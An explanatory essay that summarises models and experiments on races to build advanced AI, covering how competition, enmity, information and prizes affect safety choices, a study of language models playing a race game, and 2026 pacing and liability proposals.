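*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and then either succeeds, with probability s, or causes a disaster, with probability 1 − s.

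A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit cut, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time with n teams. These effects balance when

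s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More rivals therefore mean less safety, and so does more enmity. A larger μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to races in which μ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster: nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
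|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge increases the danger because teams can see when cutting safety would help them. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking fewer precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. That is just low enough to stop the second team from gaining by undercutting it, so the danger is greater when the race is close.

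Two of these patterns have exceptions. Making all capabilities public can make the race safer. With two teams, a μ of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 35% if all capabilities are public and 72% if each team knows only its own. More rivals can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

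Public benchmarks give AI developers much of the information that increases risk in the model. But outsiders need benchmarks to judge what new systems can do, so this isn't a good enough reason to abolish them. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

The model assumes that cutting safety always makes a team faster, that the first team to finish takes everything, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a slower developer could cause one too. The model also has each team choose its safety level only once, whereas real developers can watch their rivals and respond.

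### An experiment with repeated choices

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could respond to each other. It paired participants recruited online as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

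A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe each expect 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once, while the other keeps choosing Safe, expects about 99 points even when the maximum risk is 90%, because that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback.

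Before collecting the data, the researchers registered their main hypotheses. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and they expected a separate test of willingness to gamble to predict who would choose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe almost equally often at 60% and 90%.

The researchers added the 10% group after people had not behaved as their original model predicted. Unsafe play in this group differed from both other groups by about a third of a standard deviation. A figure caption in the paper describes it as lower, but the regressions and discussion indicate that it was higher, which is more plausible.

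The better-known findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, meaning that the researchers chose these analyses after seeing the data. Anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some that arose by chance, so these findings are hypotheses to test in a new experiment.

The clearest pattern was that players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe, with odds about 1.9 times as high. In the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

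The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This increase was barely significant when the analysis accounted for a player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

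The rules may also explain part of the pattern. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe without expecting one. A real developer in last place can still cause an accident. The experiment also left out reputation, regulation and harm to other people, so it tests only how people treat a risk to themselves.

### Language models in the same game

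Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) gave the same game to seven language models and compared their first five rounds with those of 340 people. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among the models, the figure ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

Individual people also varied more than individual runs of a model. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while every run of Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, about as often as people did, but more than half of its runs matched none of the patterns. Researchers therefore can't substitute many copies of one model for a varied group of people.

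Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. In these races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described an executive at the risk-taking end of a gambling scale, the model instead chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%).

A model can choose a valid move without understanding the race. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the effect of a move only 22% of the time. They did not run this full test on the other models and describe their findings as exploratory. But if companies let AI agents make such decisions, the choice of model and the wording of its instructions could matter as much as the rules of the race.

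### Splitting the pressure to race into three parts

Developers may race because they want to beat each other, because others bear much of the danger, or because they want their profits sooner. Gan (2026) tries to measure each reason in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, which lowers the danger at every later stage. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three. Without a catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and those that arrive earlier are more likely to win it.

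For one developer, a month's delay has two costs. Its profits arrive later, which costs 0.25% of their value, and its odds of winning the prize get worse, which costs another 2.5%. The delay must therefore bring a benefit of at least 2.75%. But one developer slowing down reduces the total danger by only a third as much as all three slowing down together. A developer will accept the delay only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative danger by 3 × 2.75%, or 8.25%. In general,

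required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In the main example, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5.

| Reason to go faster | Formula | Required reduction per month of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier profits (discounting) | r | 0.25% |
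| Danger borne by others | (N − 1) × r | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | κ × (N − 1) × π | 7.5% |

If one rule set the same pace for all three, only the 0.25% would remain, because an equal delay doesn't change who wins. In the model, racing developers finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best common rule lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%.

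The 7.5% is so large partly because each developer ignores the danger to others, although the table makes the contest look almost solely responsible. If developers competed for the prize but took full account of the danger from their own research, the required reduction would fall to 2.75% and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Removing the contest instead would lower the chance to 12%. The contest therefore explains 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, and 39% if he removes it after making developers account for the danger, for an average of 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these three shares are 69%, 20% and 44%.

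All of these figures rest on assumptions. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chooses κ so that the model reproduces this. The contest's 7.5% is therefore what remains after subtracting the shares explained by the other two reasons. If developers actually race because they think AI is less dangerous than assumed here, or because they want to beat a foreign rival, the 7.5% wrongly includes the effect of those motives.

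The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed behaviour. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, but these are general estimates, and the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

The comparison between restraint by one developer and a common rule for all developers is more useful for policy. If one developer slows to the pace that the best common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. The best common rule is hardly realistic, since it leaves just 0.06% of computing power for capability research. A common rule that delays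 the end of the takeoff by at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Judging by Gan's model, such measures would help less than they seem to. If all developers in the model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%.

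Gan finds that developers would slow down to the common rule's pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. This is consistent with the earlier result that knowledge of rivals is dangerous, because sharing the technology closes the gap between developers, whereas learning a rival's position does not. In practice, developers publish more slowly and less completely than this, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

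### Several winners, lawsuits and customers who want safety

Several AI developers sell advanced models at the same time, and customers can switch when a better model appears, so the profits don't all go to one company. In the ten-team contest, four equal prizes were enough to stop the gamble, so a shared market should weaken the incentive to take risks.

Gan's model already allows for some of this. Only half of the industry's value depends on winning, and a developer a year ahead of two level rivals has just a 55% chance of winning. If an early arrival mattered half as much, or the prize were a quarter of the industry's value, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 49%. A less decisive contest is safer, but still much more dangerous than the common rule.

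Reputation and legal liability also punish failure, but they work best for harms that a company can pay for and survive. Suppose a shortcut has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and the company taking it is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion. In Gan's model, developers still race even though they would lose everything they have at stake in a catastrophe.

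Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation to it, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is necessary but not enough on its own.

Safety can also attract customers and staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as making safety something companies compete on. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that when recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, those companies almost always became more interested in that practice.

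In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if a reputation for safety restored half of the speed lost to precautions, the effect would be the same as doubling μ. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 33% if each team knew only its own capability, and to 45% if all capabilities were public.

But the evidence on recruits comes from a chief executive describing his own company. Customers can also notice an unreliable product more easily than a missing precaution against a rare disaster. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Amodei says Anthropic can set a stronger example when it is ahead, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that this encourages rivals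 to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety.

### The pacing proposals of November 2026

Two proposals from November 2026 would change the rules for every developer. Amodei outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace overall. The first three resemble DARPA's qualifying tests, and the last two resemble Gan's common rule. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as in a contest where teams must qualify for every stage. But Constantin notes that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty, and in Gan's model a voluntary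 pledge fails because each developer gains by breaking it. Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals were coldly received outside Anthropic. The objection that such rules favour incumbents is strongest against an equal slowdown, which preserves the leader's advantage, and against audits with high fixed costs, which small companies can least afford. It is weaker against a limit on capability, because the leader would reach the limit first and its rivals could catch up.
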